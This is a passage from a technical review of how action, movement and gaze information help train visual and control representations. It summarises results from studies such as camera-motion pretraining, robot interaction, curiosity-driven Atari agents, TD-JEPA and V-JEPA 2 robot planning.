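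The ImageNet test did include a random start. Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned every layer on a few labelled photographs per category and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses:

| Labelled photographs per category | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| Slowness | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Camera movement | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 15.8 |

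Pretraining on camera movement doubled accuracy with one label per category, but with twenty it added only 1.7 points to 14.1.

The network trained on camera movement did better on two tasks that don't involve naming anything. In keypoint matching, the network is given a point on one object, such as the nose of an aeroplane, and has to find the corresponding point on another aeroplane. Its features beat those of the networks trained on 20,000 and 100,000 labelled photographs, and lost only to those of the network trained on a million. Beating the 20,000-photograph network means little, because a network with random weights beat it too. The second task was odometry, estimating the camera's movement from two pictures, using street photographs of San Francisco. After fine-tuning, the network did as well as the one trained on a million labels, or better, but it had the advantage of having already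 trained on the same task in another city.

These results fit the training objective. Predicting the camera's movement involves finding the same thing in two views and measuring how far it shifted, and keypoint matching and odometry use the same skill. The objective doesn't train the network to recognise that a van and a hatchback are both cars. Agrawal and colleagues make much the same point and suggest that occasional labels could teach the network which objects belong together.

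### Toys, a robot arm and people wearing sensors

Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, used the KITTI recordings to train an encoder for equivariance. They sorted the car's movements into driving forward, turning left and turning right, and trained a matrix for each to convert the features of the earlier frame into those of the later one. To prevent collapse, the loss also penalised a matrix for mapping a frame onto the features of frames reached by other movements. They trained the encoder with this loss and on a few labelled pictures at the same time.

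On SUN, with six labelled pictures per kind of scene, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale, the network trained with equivariance reached 1.58% accuracy. The best method that used only slowness reached 1.21%, and a network trained on the labels alone reached 0.70%. On photographs of 25 toys taken from many camera angles, accuracy was 25.1% with labels alone, 36.6% with slowness added, and 40.8% with both slowness and equivariance. Most of the improvement came from information about which pictures were neighbours, and a smaller part from information about how the camera had moved between them.

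Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016), in *The Curious Robot*, replaced the car with a robot arm that handled objects on a table. They trained one network on four tasks at once:

- predicting whether a grasp at a given angle would succeed, from about 40,000 attempts
- predicting which push had moved an object, from the pictures before and after 5,000 pushes
- predicting how the pressure on the robot's finger would rise as it poked an object, from 1,000 pokes
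- giving similar features to pictures of the same object

Pushing is inverse prediction. Grasping and poking are closer to forward prediction, with success or pressure as the target instead of the next picture.

After fine-tuning, the network classified photographs of 25 kinds of household object with 35.4% accuracy, compared with 25.0% for a network started from random weights and 62.5% for one trained on ImageNet's labels. The test photographs came from ImageNet, which favoured the network trained on its labels. An autoencoder trained on the robot's pictures reached 29.6%, so the actions added something beyond the pictures. Leaving out the grasping task lowered accuracy on the household objects and on two other sets of photographs. Leaving out the pushing task kept accuracy about the same on the household objects (35.6%), raised it slightly on the second set and lowered it on the third,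 so pushing was not the reason for the gain.

Without fine-tuning, the robot's features were better than those of a network trained on ImageNet at retrieving another picture of the same object (72.0% against 68.6%), but worse at retrieving an object of the right category (83.3% against 85.4%).

In *What Can You Learn from Your Muscles?* (2020), Ehsani, Gordon and colleagues recorded about 71 hours of 35 people going about their day. Each person wore a forehead camera, a gaze tracker and motion sensors on the torso, neck and limbs. The network learned to predict from the video where the person was looking and which of six body parts were moving. It also trained on MoCo, a standard label-free objective that teaches an encoder to recognise altered copies of the same picture. On SUN, frozen features from MoCo alone scored 15.8%. Adding gaze prediction raised this to 21.3%, adding body-movement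 prediction to 21.1%, and adding both to 22.8%.

Here the pattern of 2015 seems to reverse. Scene recognition improved by seven points, while the geometry tasks barely changed. Depth estimation error fell from 0.148 to 0.146, and the features with both signals were slightly worse than MoCo's at marking out where a person could walk. One plausible explanation is that limb movements and gaze partly reveal what a person is doing, which is related to where they are, since people chop vegetables in kitchens and pedal on roads. The movement of a car's camera carries much less information of this kind.

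### Adding the action to a standard method

By the early 2020s, label-free objectives like MoCo's had become strong enough that the useful comparison was between one of them with action information and the same one without it. Aubret, Teulière and Triesch (2024), in *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects*, ran this comparison on clips that show one object from changing angles. If $z_t$ and $z_{t'}$ are the representations of two frames from a clip and $a$ is the change of view between them, the loss is

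$$L\big(g(z_t),\, g(z_{t'})\big) + \lambda\, L\big(u(a),\, v(z_t, z_{t'})\big)$$

where $g$, $u$ and $v$ are small networks and $\lambda$ is 1. In the main version, $L$ is the contrastive loss of SimCLR, a label-free method for photographs. It makes the two lists of numbers in a matching pair similar and makes lists from different pairs dissimilar.

The first term is the standard objective applied to two frames of the same clip, and it encourages the encoder to ignore the viewing angle. The second term counteracts this. The network $u$ converts the action into a list of numbers, $v$ computes another list from the two representations, and the loss trains the two lists to match. They can only match if the representations record enough about the viewpoint to distinguish one change of view from another. The second term resembles inverse prediction, except that its target is a learned representation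 of the action rather than the raw angle.

Aubret and colleagues argue that recognising categories takes a compromise between the two. A cup seen with its handle facing away looks like a bowl, so an encoder that ignores viewpoint entirely may also ignore the handle, which distinguishes a cup from a bowl. They cite the trackball study as motivation, though its participants were faster, but not more accurate, at recognising the objects they had turned.

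The "actions" in these experiments were changes in view rather than commands issued by an agent. In one dataset, software rotated 3,574 3D toy models, and the action was the rotation angle. In two others, CO3D and MVImgNet, a camera moved around everyday objects, and the action was the change in its position and orientation. The experiments therefore test whether it helps to know how the view changed, which is only part of what an agent knows when it acts.

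The table shows how accurately a linear classifier on frozen features named the category of objects that the encoder had not seen, in per cent. The first column of results uses the standard loss on neighbouring frames, with no actions. MVImgNet has about 219,000 clips in 238 categories, and the researchers also trained on 2% and 10% of its objects:

| Training data | Neighbouring frames only | With inverse prediction | With Aubret and colleagues' loss |
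|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models | 72.3 | 71.3 | 74.8 |
| CO3D | 79.6 | 80.8 | 81.3 |
| MVImgNet, 2% | 39.6 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| MVImgNet, 10% | 73.0 | 76.8 | 78.4 |
| MVImgNet, all | 94.2 | 96.2 | 96.1 |

Their loss beats inverse prediction by 2.7 points on the smallest version of MVImgNet and by 1.6 on the next smallest, but the gap disappears on the full set. Both still beat the method without actions by about two points. Forward prediction kept everything a control task needed in Rakelly and colleagues' analysis, but here a version that predicts the next representation from the current one and the action scored 78.9% on CO3D and 36.0% on the smallest MVImgNet, below the method without actions.

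Scores above 94% leave little room for differences, so the transfer to ImageNet is more informative. Aubret and colleagues took the encoders trained on all of MVImgNet, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

| What the pretraining used | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Altered copies of single frames | 40.3% |
| Two frames from the same clip | 42.4% |
| Two frames, with inverse prediction of the action | 43.5% |
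| Two frames, with Aubret and colleagues' loss | 44.3% |

About half of the four-point gain comes from time alone, and the other half from the action. The last step, replacing inverse prediction with the paper's own loss, adds 0.8 points, but on a smaller version of ImageNet it lowers the score from 38.6% to 38.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may not be reliable.

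The advantage also depends on how many views of each object the classifier trains on. When it received only one picture of each training object, the method that pairs any two frames of a clip and uses no actions scored 73.6% with a tenth of MVImgNet, against 70.2% for the loss with actions, and 96.2% against 95.7% with the full set. This makes sense if the first method's features change less with viewpoint, because the classifier then has less to learn about angles it hasn't seen.

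Unlike the other methods, Aubret and colleagues' loss also gave similar features to different chairs seen from the same angle. On the toy models, these features were sometimes closer than those of two very different views of one chair. Inverse prediction of the raw angle arranged the views of each chair in order but did not align the views of different chairs. Aubret and colleagues think this alignment helps with categories, but they did not test it separately from the rest of the method.

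### Letting gaze choose the pictures

Movement can also help an encoder without entering the loss, by determining which images it learns from. Two studies with some of the same researchers test this with human gaze. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) used head-camera videos and eye tracking from 38 toddlers and their caregivers, who played with 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The researchers cropped each frame to a small area around where the toddler was looking and trained an encoder to give similar features to crops close in time. A linear classifier then had to name the toy.

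With the toddlers' real gaze, accuracy was 86.3%. It fell to 83.8% when the cut-out came from the centre of the frame, which keeps the head movements but removes the eye movements, and to 73.6% when the cut-outs came from random places. Training on the whole frame gave 78.4%. The toddlers looked at the toys they were holding for longer than the adults did, and recordings with longer looks at one object tended to produce better features. These results fit the explanation of the trackball study that attributes the benefit to controlling what to look at and when. The encoder received the pictures selected by the eye movements but no information about the movements themselves.

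The benefit was smaller in more varied videos. Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (*Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, 2025) trained models on about 3,600 hours of head-camera video from 931 people. They had eye tracking for only 45 hours, so they used a model to predict the gaze for the rest. A linear classifier on ImageNet scored 50.6% with cut-outs around the gaze and 49.0% with the whole frame. Most of that gain came from using a smaller area of the frame rather than from following the eye movements. Cut-outs around the gaze scored less than one point higher than cut-outs from the centre of the frame on every group of tasks except recognising individual objects, where they scored four points higher, mainly because of one dataset. Scene recognition worsened as the cut-outs got smaller, presumably because a scene is mostly background.

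Aubret and colleagues' MVImgNet experiments also used a ResNet-50 and reached 44.3% on ImageNet. Schaumlöffel and colleagues reached 50.6% with ordinary video and no actions, but they used ten times as many pictures, which showed daily life rather than single objects.

A robot can also learn to choose the images it learns from. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the exploration policy maximises the same contrastive loss that the encoder minimises, which leads the robot to views that the encoder handles badly. The paper's own method, DySCOVER, adds a world model to this loop to test whether predicting the effects of actions helps a robot that already looks for informative views.

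### Compared with the best label-free image features

The strongest label-free features for recognition come from models trained only on still photographs, without actions or video. A linear classifier on the frozen features of *DINOv3* (2025) scores 88.4% on ImageNet, compared with 87.3% for DINOv2 and 89.3% for the best model trained on pictures with text. DINOv3's score is about twice the 44.3% of Aubret and colleagues.

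Much of this gap has nothing to do with actions. The training images seem to matter more than model size. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, DINOv3 learned from roughly 1.7 billion images, about twelve times as many as DINOv2. MVImgNet has about 6.5 million frames of only 219,000 objects, so most frames are near-repeats of others. DINOv3 is also larger, with about 7 billion weights compared with about 25 million for a ResNet-50. But its smaller "B" version, with roughly 86 million weights, still scores 83.6%, according to *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), although its developers trained it to imitate the large one.

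Training on still photographs has also caught up on correspondence, where the features from camera movement did best in 2015. At that time, it took a million labelled photographs to beat 20,500 frames with camera movement at matching keypoints. Another test gives the outline of an object in the first frame of a video and follows it through the later frames by comparing the features of small patches. On a standard set of such videos, *DINOv3*, which was trained without labels or camera movement, scores 83.3 out of 100, against 62.9 for SigLIP 2, a model trained on pictures with text.

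None of these studies adds an action loss to training on the scale of DINOv2, so they don't show whether action information would still help at that scale. Their results suggest that any gain in recognising categories would be small. Aubret and colleagues' method no longer beat inverse prediction on their largest dataset, and it scored about two points higher than training without actions on both that dataset and ImageNet. When Ghaemi and colleagues withheld the rotations from seq-JEPA, category accuracy hardly changed.

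Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested how well VGGT perceives three-dimensional shape. VGGT is a network trained on several photographs of a scene to predict where the camera was for each one and how far away each point is. Predicting the camera's position is close to what Agrawal, Carreira and Malik trained their network to do in 2015. In each trial, two pictures show the same object from different angles and a third shows another object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. The objects include everyday things and abstract shapes that have no names.

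On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2 scored 28.5. VGGT's first stage is a frozen DINOv2 encoder, so its improvement over DINOv2 came from the layers trained on camera position and depth. VGGT was also less confident on the trials that people found harder.

Bonnen and colleagues did not separate the contribution of camera position from that of depth. A moving agent would have to measure depth with some other sense, such as stereo vision. The researchers also scored the two networks differently, using VGGT's own estimate of how reliable its depth predictions were but comparing the features of whole pictures for DINOv2. A trained probe might therefore have extracted more from DINOv2.

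Learning about shape may not require any record of the camera's movement either. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) uses ordinary video, guesses which pixels belong to the same object from how patches of the picture move together, and trains an encoder to reproduce that grouping from a single frame. The resulting features transferred best to tasks that depend on geometry or on telling individual objects apart, such as estimating depth and detecting objects in three dimensions. The paper recommends combining this training with objectives aimed at categories, because motion shows the boundaries between objects but not what the objects are.

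## Transfer to control tasks

The benefits of learning from one's own actions may appear in control tasks rather than in recognition. A network that has already learned how a joystick moves a paddle, for example, has part of what it needs to play well. An agent that starts from such features may need less practice to learn a new task from rewards. It may need no practice if it can use its forward predictor to plan towards a new goal.

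### Pretraining for Atari games

Shelhamer and colleagues first tested how much of the training in reinforcement learning goes into learning features. They took an agent that had learned an Atari game, erased the weights of the output layers that choose its actions and estimate future reward, and retrained it. The agent recovered its skill far faster than it had first acquired it, so learning the features seemed to be the slow part.

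They then recorded random play in four games, pretrained a network on the recordings with several losses, and let it learn from reward as usual. The table compares the area under its learning curve with that of a network that started from random weights, so 1 means no benefit:

| Pretraining | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse prediction | 0.44 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
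| Spotting a frame from the wrong moment | 1.51 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Predicting the reward | 1.46 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.54 |
| All three | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

The combination averaged about 1.2, but it included the game's reward. Inverse prediction, the only one of the three losses that uses actions, gained at most 7% and did much worse than a random start on Pong. In Qbert, the inverse network predicted the right action 17.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing, so it had learned almost nothing about what the actions do.

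### Random features and curiosity

Learned features also have to outperform untrained ones. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was the prediction error of their forward network, as in earlier work on curiosity. They varied how the agents computed the features that this network predicts, and used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

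Across 48 Atari games, the curious agent outscored random play in 75% of games with inverse-prediction features and in 70% with features from a network with fixed random weights. The learned features beat the random ones in only 55% of games. Burda and colleagues suggest that random features do well because they never change, which gives the forward network a fixed target, and because Atari's images are simple enough for a random network to preserve what matters.

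Learned features had an advantage on new levels of Super Mario Bros. After curiosity-driven training on one level, both kinds of agent explored a second level with the same daytime colours better than an agent that started from scratch. On a night-time level, only the agent with inverse features benefited from the earlier training. This evidence is limited to two pairs of levels. It is also indirect, because the features set the agent's reward while a separate network chose its actions.

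### What the recordings contain

A year after SPR, Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used its forward loss to pretrain a network on recorded Atari play, with the rewards left out. They added inverse prediction and a goal-reaching loss, which picks a state as the goal and trains the network to estimate which actions lead there soonest. The network then learned each of 26 games from about two hours of its own play. The table gives median scores, on the scale where random play scores 0 and a human 1:

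| Recordings used for pretraining | Steps recorded per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.343 |
| Random play | 6 million | 0.326 |
| Play by a curious agent | 6 million | 0.456 |
| Early play by agents learning from the score | 5 million | 0.589 |
| Play from all stages of such an agent's training | 3 million | 0.679 |

The shortest recordings worked best, so their content mattered more than their length. Recordings of random play slightly lowered the median, although they helped in 16 of the 26 games. A random player rarely gets far into a game, so its recordings miss much of what a better player would see.

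The two most useful sets of recordings came from agents that were learning to earn points, so the score affected what the recordings showed even though the pretraining losses never used it. Skilled play was not necessary, because the agents in the early recordings had a median score of only 0.028. However, Schwarzer and colleagues found that the more points the recorded episodes contained, the better the pretrained network later performed, with diminishing returns.

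Imitation could account for part of the gain. A network pretrained to copy the players' actions in the best recordings reached 0.548 after fine-tuning, more than halfway through the improvement from 0.343 to 0.679.

The median also depended on the choice of losses, falling to 0.009 with forward prediction alone, compared with 0.411 for inverse prediction alone and 0.629 for both together. With forward prediction alone, the encoder partially collapsed, giving very similar features to different states. This fits the suspicion in the SPR paper that learning from reward at the same time had kept SPR's features apart.

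Fine-tuning could also damage good features. At the ordinary learning rate, the pretrained network scored 0.429, worse than the 0.499 it reached with a frozen encoder. It reached the full 0.679 only when the learning rate for the pretrained parts was a hundred times lower.

The baseline of 0.343 was weak, because SPR had already reached 0.415 without any pretraining, using a small network of three convolutional layers. Schwarzer and colleagues used a larger network, which learns poorly from two hours of play when it starts from random weights. With the small network, pretraining on the same recordings gave 0.423, hardly more than SPR without pretraining.

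### General image features

Encoders trained on photographs unrelated to the task are another baseline for an encoder trained on an agent's experience. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) froze several such encoders and trained policies on their features to imitate expert demonstrations. The tasks included finding a place in a simulated home, opening kitchen doors with a robot arm, and turning a pen in a robot hand. Every pretrained encoder did better than both a frozen random network and an encoder trained from scratch with the policy.

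Parisi and colleagues trained MoCo on frames from expert demonstrations of the tasks themselves. The resulting features were about as good as those from ordinary photographs for navigation, and worse for the other tasks. The demonstrations were a small and uniform source of pictures, so a larger and more varied collection might have closed the gap. None of these encoders learned from actions, so the study provides a strong baseline for features that do, but does not measure how they would compare.

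Features that suit recognition did not always suit control. Training MoCo to ignore cropping but not colour changes gave better features on average than training it with the usual mixture of image alterations. Navigation worked best with the encoder's last layer, and fine movements with earlier layers, which preserve more spatial detail. When Parisi and colleagues combined three layers, policies did about as well as those given the simulator's exact state, and better on the kitchen tasks. DINO-WM also relies on the usefulness of general image features for control, and adds a predictor for planning.

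These comparisons used only imitation learning. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (2023) tested 14 pretrained encoders and found that how well an encoder works depends heavily on the method used to train the policy. Rankings from imitation learning may therefore not hold under reinforcement learning.

### Planning from reward-free recordings

In LeWorldModel's planning tests, every goal lay 25 steps ahead on a recorded path, so the recordings always contained a route to the goal. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied what the recordings covered in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They compared their planner, PLDM, with five methods that learn a policy instead of planning, using 23 datasets from two navigation environments.

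Four of the five methods learn a policy for reaching a given goal, using recorded states as goals during training. The fifth, HILP, learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps separate them. It also learns a policy that can move in any direction through that feature space.

In the first environment a point has to travel through a door into another room within 200 steps. About 35% of the recorded paths normally pass through the door. Sobal and colleagues made a second dataset of the same size, three million steps, in which none do, although it still shows both rooms. Success rates in per cent:

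| Method | Some paths cross | No path crosses |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL, the best goal-reaching policy | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| Imitation with goals | 86.0 | 8.4 |

PLDM, the planner, did worst when the recordings were good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from well-directed paths because it learns what each move does rather than how to behave. When no recorded path crossed between the rooms, its success rate fell by more than half, but it still did better than the goal-reaching policies, which were never trained to reach a goal in the other room. They attribute HILP's perfect score to how its feature space is arranged, which seems to let it join paths from the two rooms.

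Other gaps in the data hurt the planner less. When each step went in a random direction, a recorded path typically spanned only about 10 of the picture's 64 pixels, compared with 28 in the good recordings. PLDM and HILP held up best on such data. A model can learn the effects of actions as well from random moves as from purposeful ones, but a policy trained to reach goals hardly ever sees a distant goal in such data. PLDM also needed the least data, succeeding almost half the time after training on a few thousand steps.

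To test transfer in the second environment, Sobal and colleagues recorded random movement in 5 to 40 mazes, always for one million steps in total, and then tested the agents in mazes with other layouts. In a single fixed maze, all six methods had succeeded at least 97% of the time. In unfamiliar mazes, PLDM still worked after training on only five layouts, while the other methods failed more often the more a maze differed from the training mazes.

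The agent can't move walls, but they determine where its moves lead, so forward prediction favors features that record them. The network's design may also have helped. PLDM's features for this environment form a map of the maze, and the predictor computes each cell of the next map from nearby cells only, so a rule it learns about one wall applies to walls anywhere.

A planner can also take on a different kind of task without retraining. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of PLDM's planning objective so that it maximised the distance to a given state, then used it to evade a pursuer. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, whose policy they reversed in the same way. Planning took 13.4 seconds per episode, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a learned policy. All of these tasks are simple navigation, and Sobal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results extend to physical robots.

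### One set of features for many rewards

HILP avoids the computation of planning by learning its policies in advance. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) also learns its policies in advance, but uses forward prediction over long stretches of time. It trains all its parts on recordings without rewards and needs no further training for a new reward.

It relies on an idea called successor features. Suppose a task encoder $\psi$ describes each state with two numbers, one that is 1 when a robot is in the kitchen and one that is 1 when the lamp is on. For each action, the robot predicts the total of each number over the future, with later moments counting for less:

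$$F(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Suppose one action has totals of 5 for being in the kitchen and 1 for the lamp being on, and another has totals of 6 and 4. If a new task gives a point for being in the kitchen and subtracts one while the lamp is on, the first action is better, because its value is $5 - 1 = 4$ and the second's is $6 - 4 = 2$. If only the kitchen counts, the second is better, with a value of 6 compared with 5. In general, if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $z$, an action's value is the same weighted sum of its totals.

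The totals depend on how the robot behaves after the first action. TD-JEPA therefore learns a family of policies, one for each set of weights $z$, and a predictor $T$ of the totals under each policy. A second encoder, $\phi$, supplies the predictor and the policies with their view of the current state. For a recorded move from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, the loss is

$$\lVert T(\phi(s), a, z) - \psi(s') - \gamma\, T(\phi(s'), a', z) \rVert^2$$

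where $a'$ is the action that policy $z$ would choose next. No gradient flows through the last two terms, which act as the target. The target adds the features of the next state to the predictor's own estimate of everything after that, so single recorded steps are enough, even if someone else's policy produced them. A second loss with the roles of the two encoders exchanged trains $\psi$.

Bagatella and colleagues keep the encoders separate because control and tasks may require different information. A robot needs its joint positions to walk, but its task in a large building may depend only on which room the robot is in.

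For a new task, the agent needs a sample of states with their rewards. Linear regression finds the weights $z$ that best fit those rewards, and the agent follows the corresponding policy. Across 65 walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, TD-JEPA matched or beat earlier methods of this kind, with the clearest advantage when the input was pixels. Its features were also a better starting point for further training than random weights.

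The method can only handle rewards that are weighted sums of its features. With the kitchen and lamp features, a robot could not represent a reward that gives a point for being in the kitchen only when the lamp is off. The method would also fail if the encoder had dropped the property the reward depends on.

By October 2026, researchers were using TD-JEPA as a baseline on shared benchmarks. *TwinJEPA* (You and Du, 2026) points out that TD-JEPA's loss treats each recorded action separately and never compares two actions taken from nearly the same state. TwinJEPA searches the recordings for such pairs and chooses a goal for which the two outcomes differ most. The encoder then learns to predict how large the difference is and which action was better.

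Their comparison is careful because both versions share the network, data, random seeds and training budget and differ only in the added loss. That loss raised the average score on all five benchmarks where the agent received the simulator's state, but the size of the gain and its consistency across seeds varied widely. The loss also requires a rule for which states count as nearly the same. In a task where a four-legged robot runs through a maze, You and Du matched states by the robot's position on the floor, so they told the method in advance what mattered. They took the scores of several other methods from published papers, so those comparisons are less controlled.

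*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses passive prediction instead. Its predictor estimates a representation of the next stretch of a recording from past states and actions, but not upcoming actions, and this forecast guides a policy. The agent then adapts to an unseen reward through limited practice. It outperformed earlier methods of its kind on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control tasks. During pretraining, the policy also learns to copy the recorded actions, so the result doesn't separate the contribution of prediction from that of imitation.

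### Goals that depend on what the agent can't control

In the analysis by Rakelly and colleagues, an encoder trained on inverse prediction may discard the colour of a traffic light, because the car's actions don't affect it. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020), in *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, provide something close to a test. They trained encoders on 20 hours of driving in a simulated town, driven either by a competent autopilot or at random. A linear probe on the frozen features then had to detect hazards in a different town. The scores combine missed hazards and false alarms, and 100 is perfect:

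| Pretraining | Pedestrian ahead | Vehicle ahead | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 50 | 42 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 37 | 75 | 47 |
| Inverse prediction, random driving | 26 | 49 | 59 |
| Inverse prediction, competent driving | 45 | 66 | 73 |
| Forward and inverse prediction, random driving | 20 | 38 | 16 |
| Forward and inverse prediction, competent driving | 50 | 51 | 58 |

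Inverse features learned from random driving were no better than an untrained network's at detecting pedestrians and vehicles, but those learned from competent driving were much better. A good driver brakes for a pedestrian, so seeing the pedestrian helps to predict the braking. This dependence on the driving policy is useful for driving, though Ivashkov and colleagues count it as a limitation.

This account doesn't explain why random driving also improved the detection of red lights, from 42 to 59. Perhaps the probe could use clues about how close the car was to a junction, which the car's movement helps to reveal. The two sets of recordings also show different things, since the random driver ended up on pavements and in collisions.

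Predicting the effects of actions may not have been necessary. Xiao and colleagues also pretrained an encoder by imitation, training it to predict the autopilot's action from the current picture alone. With 50 hours of competent driving, it scored 47, 81 and 75 on the three hazards, compared with 49, 78 and 70 for inverse prediction. Most of the useful information probably came from the driver's choices rather than their consequences.

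Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on about five hours of labelled driving and had it drive among ordinary traffic. The table gives the percentage of trips completed, using the best of three trained models for each method:

| Pretraining | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 37 |
| Labelled photographs (ImageNet) | 89 | 19 |
| Inverse prediction | 82 | 67 |
| Imitation | 91 | 61 |

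In the familiar town, pretraining with inverse prediction helped little and worked less well than pretraining on photographs. In the new town, inverse prediction worked best, and the network pretrained on photographs did worse than one without pretraining. Xiao and colleagues used a modest image encoder that predates DINOv2, so their results don't show how action-based features would compare with those of today's best encoders.

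The opposite problem arises when an agent controls something irrelevant. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent then learned to reach the goal much more slowly, even with features from inverse prediction. Unlike static that appears by itself, a change of channel reveals which action the agent took, so the inverse loss trains the encoder to represent it.

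### Tracing a gain to its cause

Psychologists faced the problem of attributing transfer to earlier experience long before machine learning researchers did. Edward Tolman reviewed experiments in which rats explored a maze without food. When food appeared, they quickly ran almost as well as rats that had received it from the start. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) discuss these experiments in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a review of agents that learn throughout their lives. The rats' knowledge showed only in how fast they improved compared with a control group. Meinert and colleagues therefore ask researchers to include a matched agent without the earlier experience, and to state clearly which rewards were active during that experience and what the designers supplied.

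Few control experiments meet this standard. Shelhamer et al. and Schwarzer et al. (2021) included matched agents without pretraining, but the larger gains in the 2021 study came from recordings that the score had influenced. Methods that train on prediction and reward together, such as SPR and Ego-Foresight, provide only partial evidence because the reward may have determined what the features contain.

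Planning makes the cause of success easier to trace. PLDM never received rewards, so they can't explain how it reaches a goal in a maze it has never seen. Ivashkov and colleagues report similar evidence from planning, but they used planning success to tune the weight of the inverse loss. Neither result shows how much of the success comes from the encoder and how much from the predictor or the search.

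Earlier experience can also help without improving the features. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment by Wołczyk and others, who changed only how an agent explored at the start of each new task. The agent followed policies it had learned on earlier tasks instead of acting at random, and this improved transfer on average. An agent that seems to benefit from better features may instead be reaching informative situations sooner.

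Learning without rewards has theoretical support. Jin and others proved that in small, finite environments an agent can explore without any reward and gather enough data to compute a near-optimal policy for any reward specified later. Like most of the experiments, this result assumes a separate exploration phase that ends before the reward is specified. Meinert and colleagues found no evidence of a single agent that keeps learning this way while pursuing rewards, retains what it learns in a fixed amount of memory, and uses it when an unannounced goal makes it relevant.

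## Learning from video when few or no actions are recorded

Video without recorded actions is so plentiful that a network might learn nearly everything it needs from that video alone. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to build a model that can plan. Rakelly and colleagues proved that a network can satisfy a passive prediction objective while discarding information about what the agent controls, but a trained network may keep much more than the objective requires.

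### V-JEPA 2 and its 62 hours of robot data

V-JEPA 2 trains on video clips with some patches hidden. A predictor estimates the representations of the hidden patches from the visible ones, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets, as in SPR. The largest encoder has about a billion weights. A classifier trained on its frozen features named the movement in short clips, such as throwing or uncovering something, with 77.3% accuracy. DINOv2, which learned from still images, scored 50.7% on the same clips, though it is slightly better at recognising photographs.

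To control a robot, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million weights, the only part of the system that received actions. The recordings come from DROID, a collection in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. Seven numbers per frame describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The predictor therefore learns from the arm's measured movement rather than the operator's command. Assran and colleagues call the videos "unlabeled" because they left out rewards and task descriptions, although the movements were recorded.

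They then tried the model on the same type of arm in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID. It plans towards a goal picture by sampling action sequences, as LeWorldModel does, but carries out only the first action before searching again. The rival, Octo, is a policy that learned by imitation from over a million robot trajectories and then from DROID. The table gives success in per cent, averaged over the two laboratories with ten trials in each:

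| Task | Octo, cup | Octo, box | V-JEPA 2, cup | V-JEPA 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 15 | 0 | 65 | 25 |
| Move while holding it | 15 | 70 | 75 | 75 |
| Pick it up and place it | 15 | 10 | 80 | 65 |

For the last task, a person also gave the model two intermediate goal pictures, which may be why V-JEPA 2 did better on it than on grasping alone.

V-JEPA 2's predictor learned from about 23,000 trajectories, a small fraction of Octo's action data. But because V-JEPA 2 plans while Octo imitates, we can't tell from the table how much of V-JEPA 2's lead comes from its million hours of video. More video was not enough by itself. Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours and then adapted to DROID, never completed a pick-and-place trial in the laboratory where the researchers compared it with V-JEPA 2. However, Cosmos's planner considered only a tenth as many candidate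 actions, because even then each decision took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

The model could not learn from internet video how this arm's movements look from this camera. The predictor has to infer from the image which direction is left for the arm, often without seeing the robot's base. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one test the correct action was a move of about 10 centimetres, and the action the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long.

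### A predictor trained without actions

V-JEPA 2's robot planning did not use the model's original predictor, which was trained on internet video. In *V-JEPA Policy*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a predictor trained without actions can help with control. They started from a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. One network predicts the features of later frames, and a second uses the first one's internal state to produce the robot's movements.

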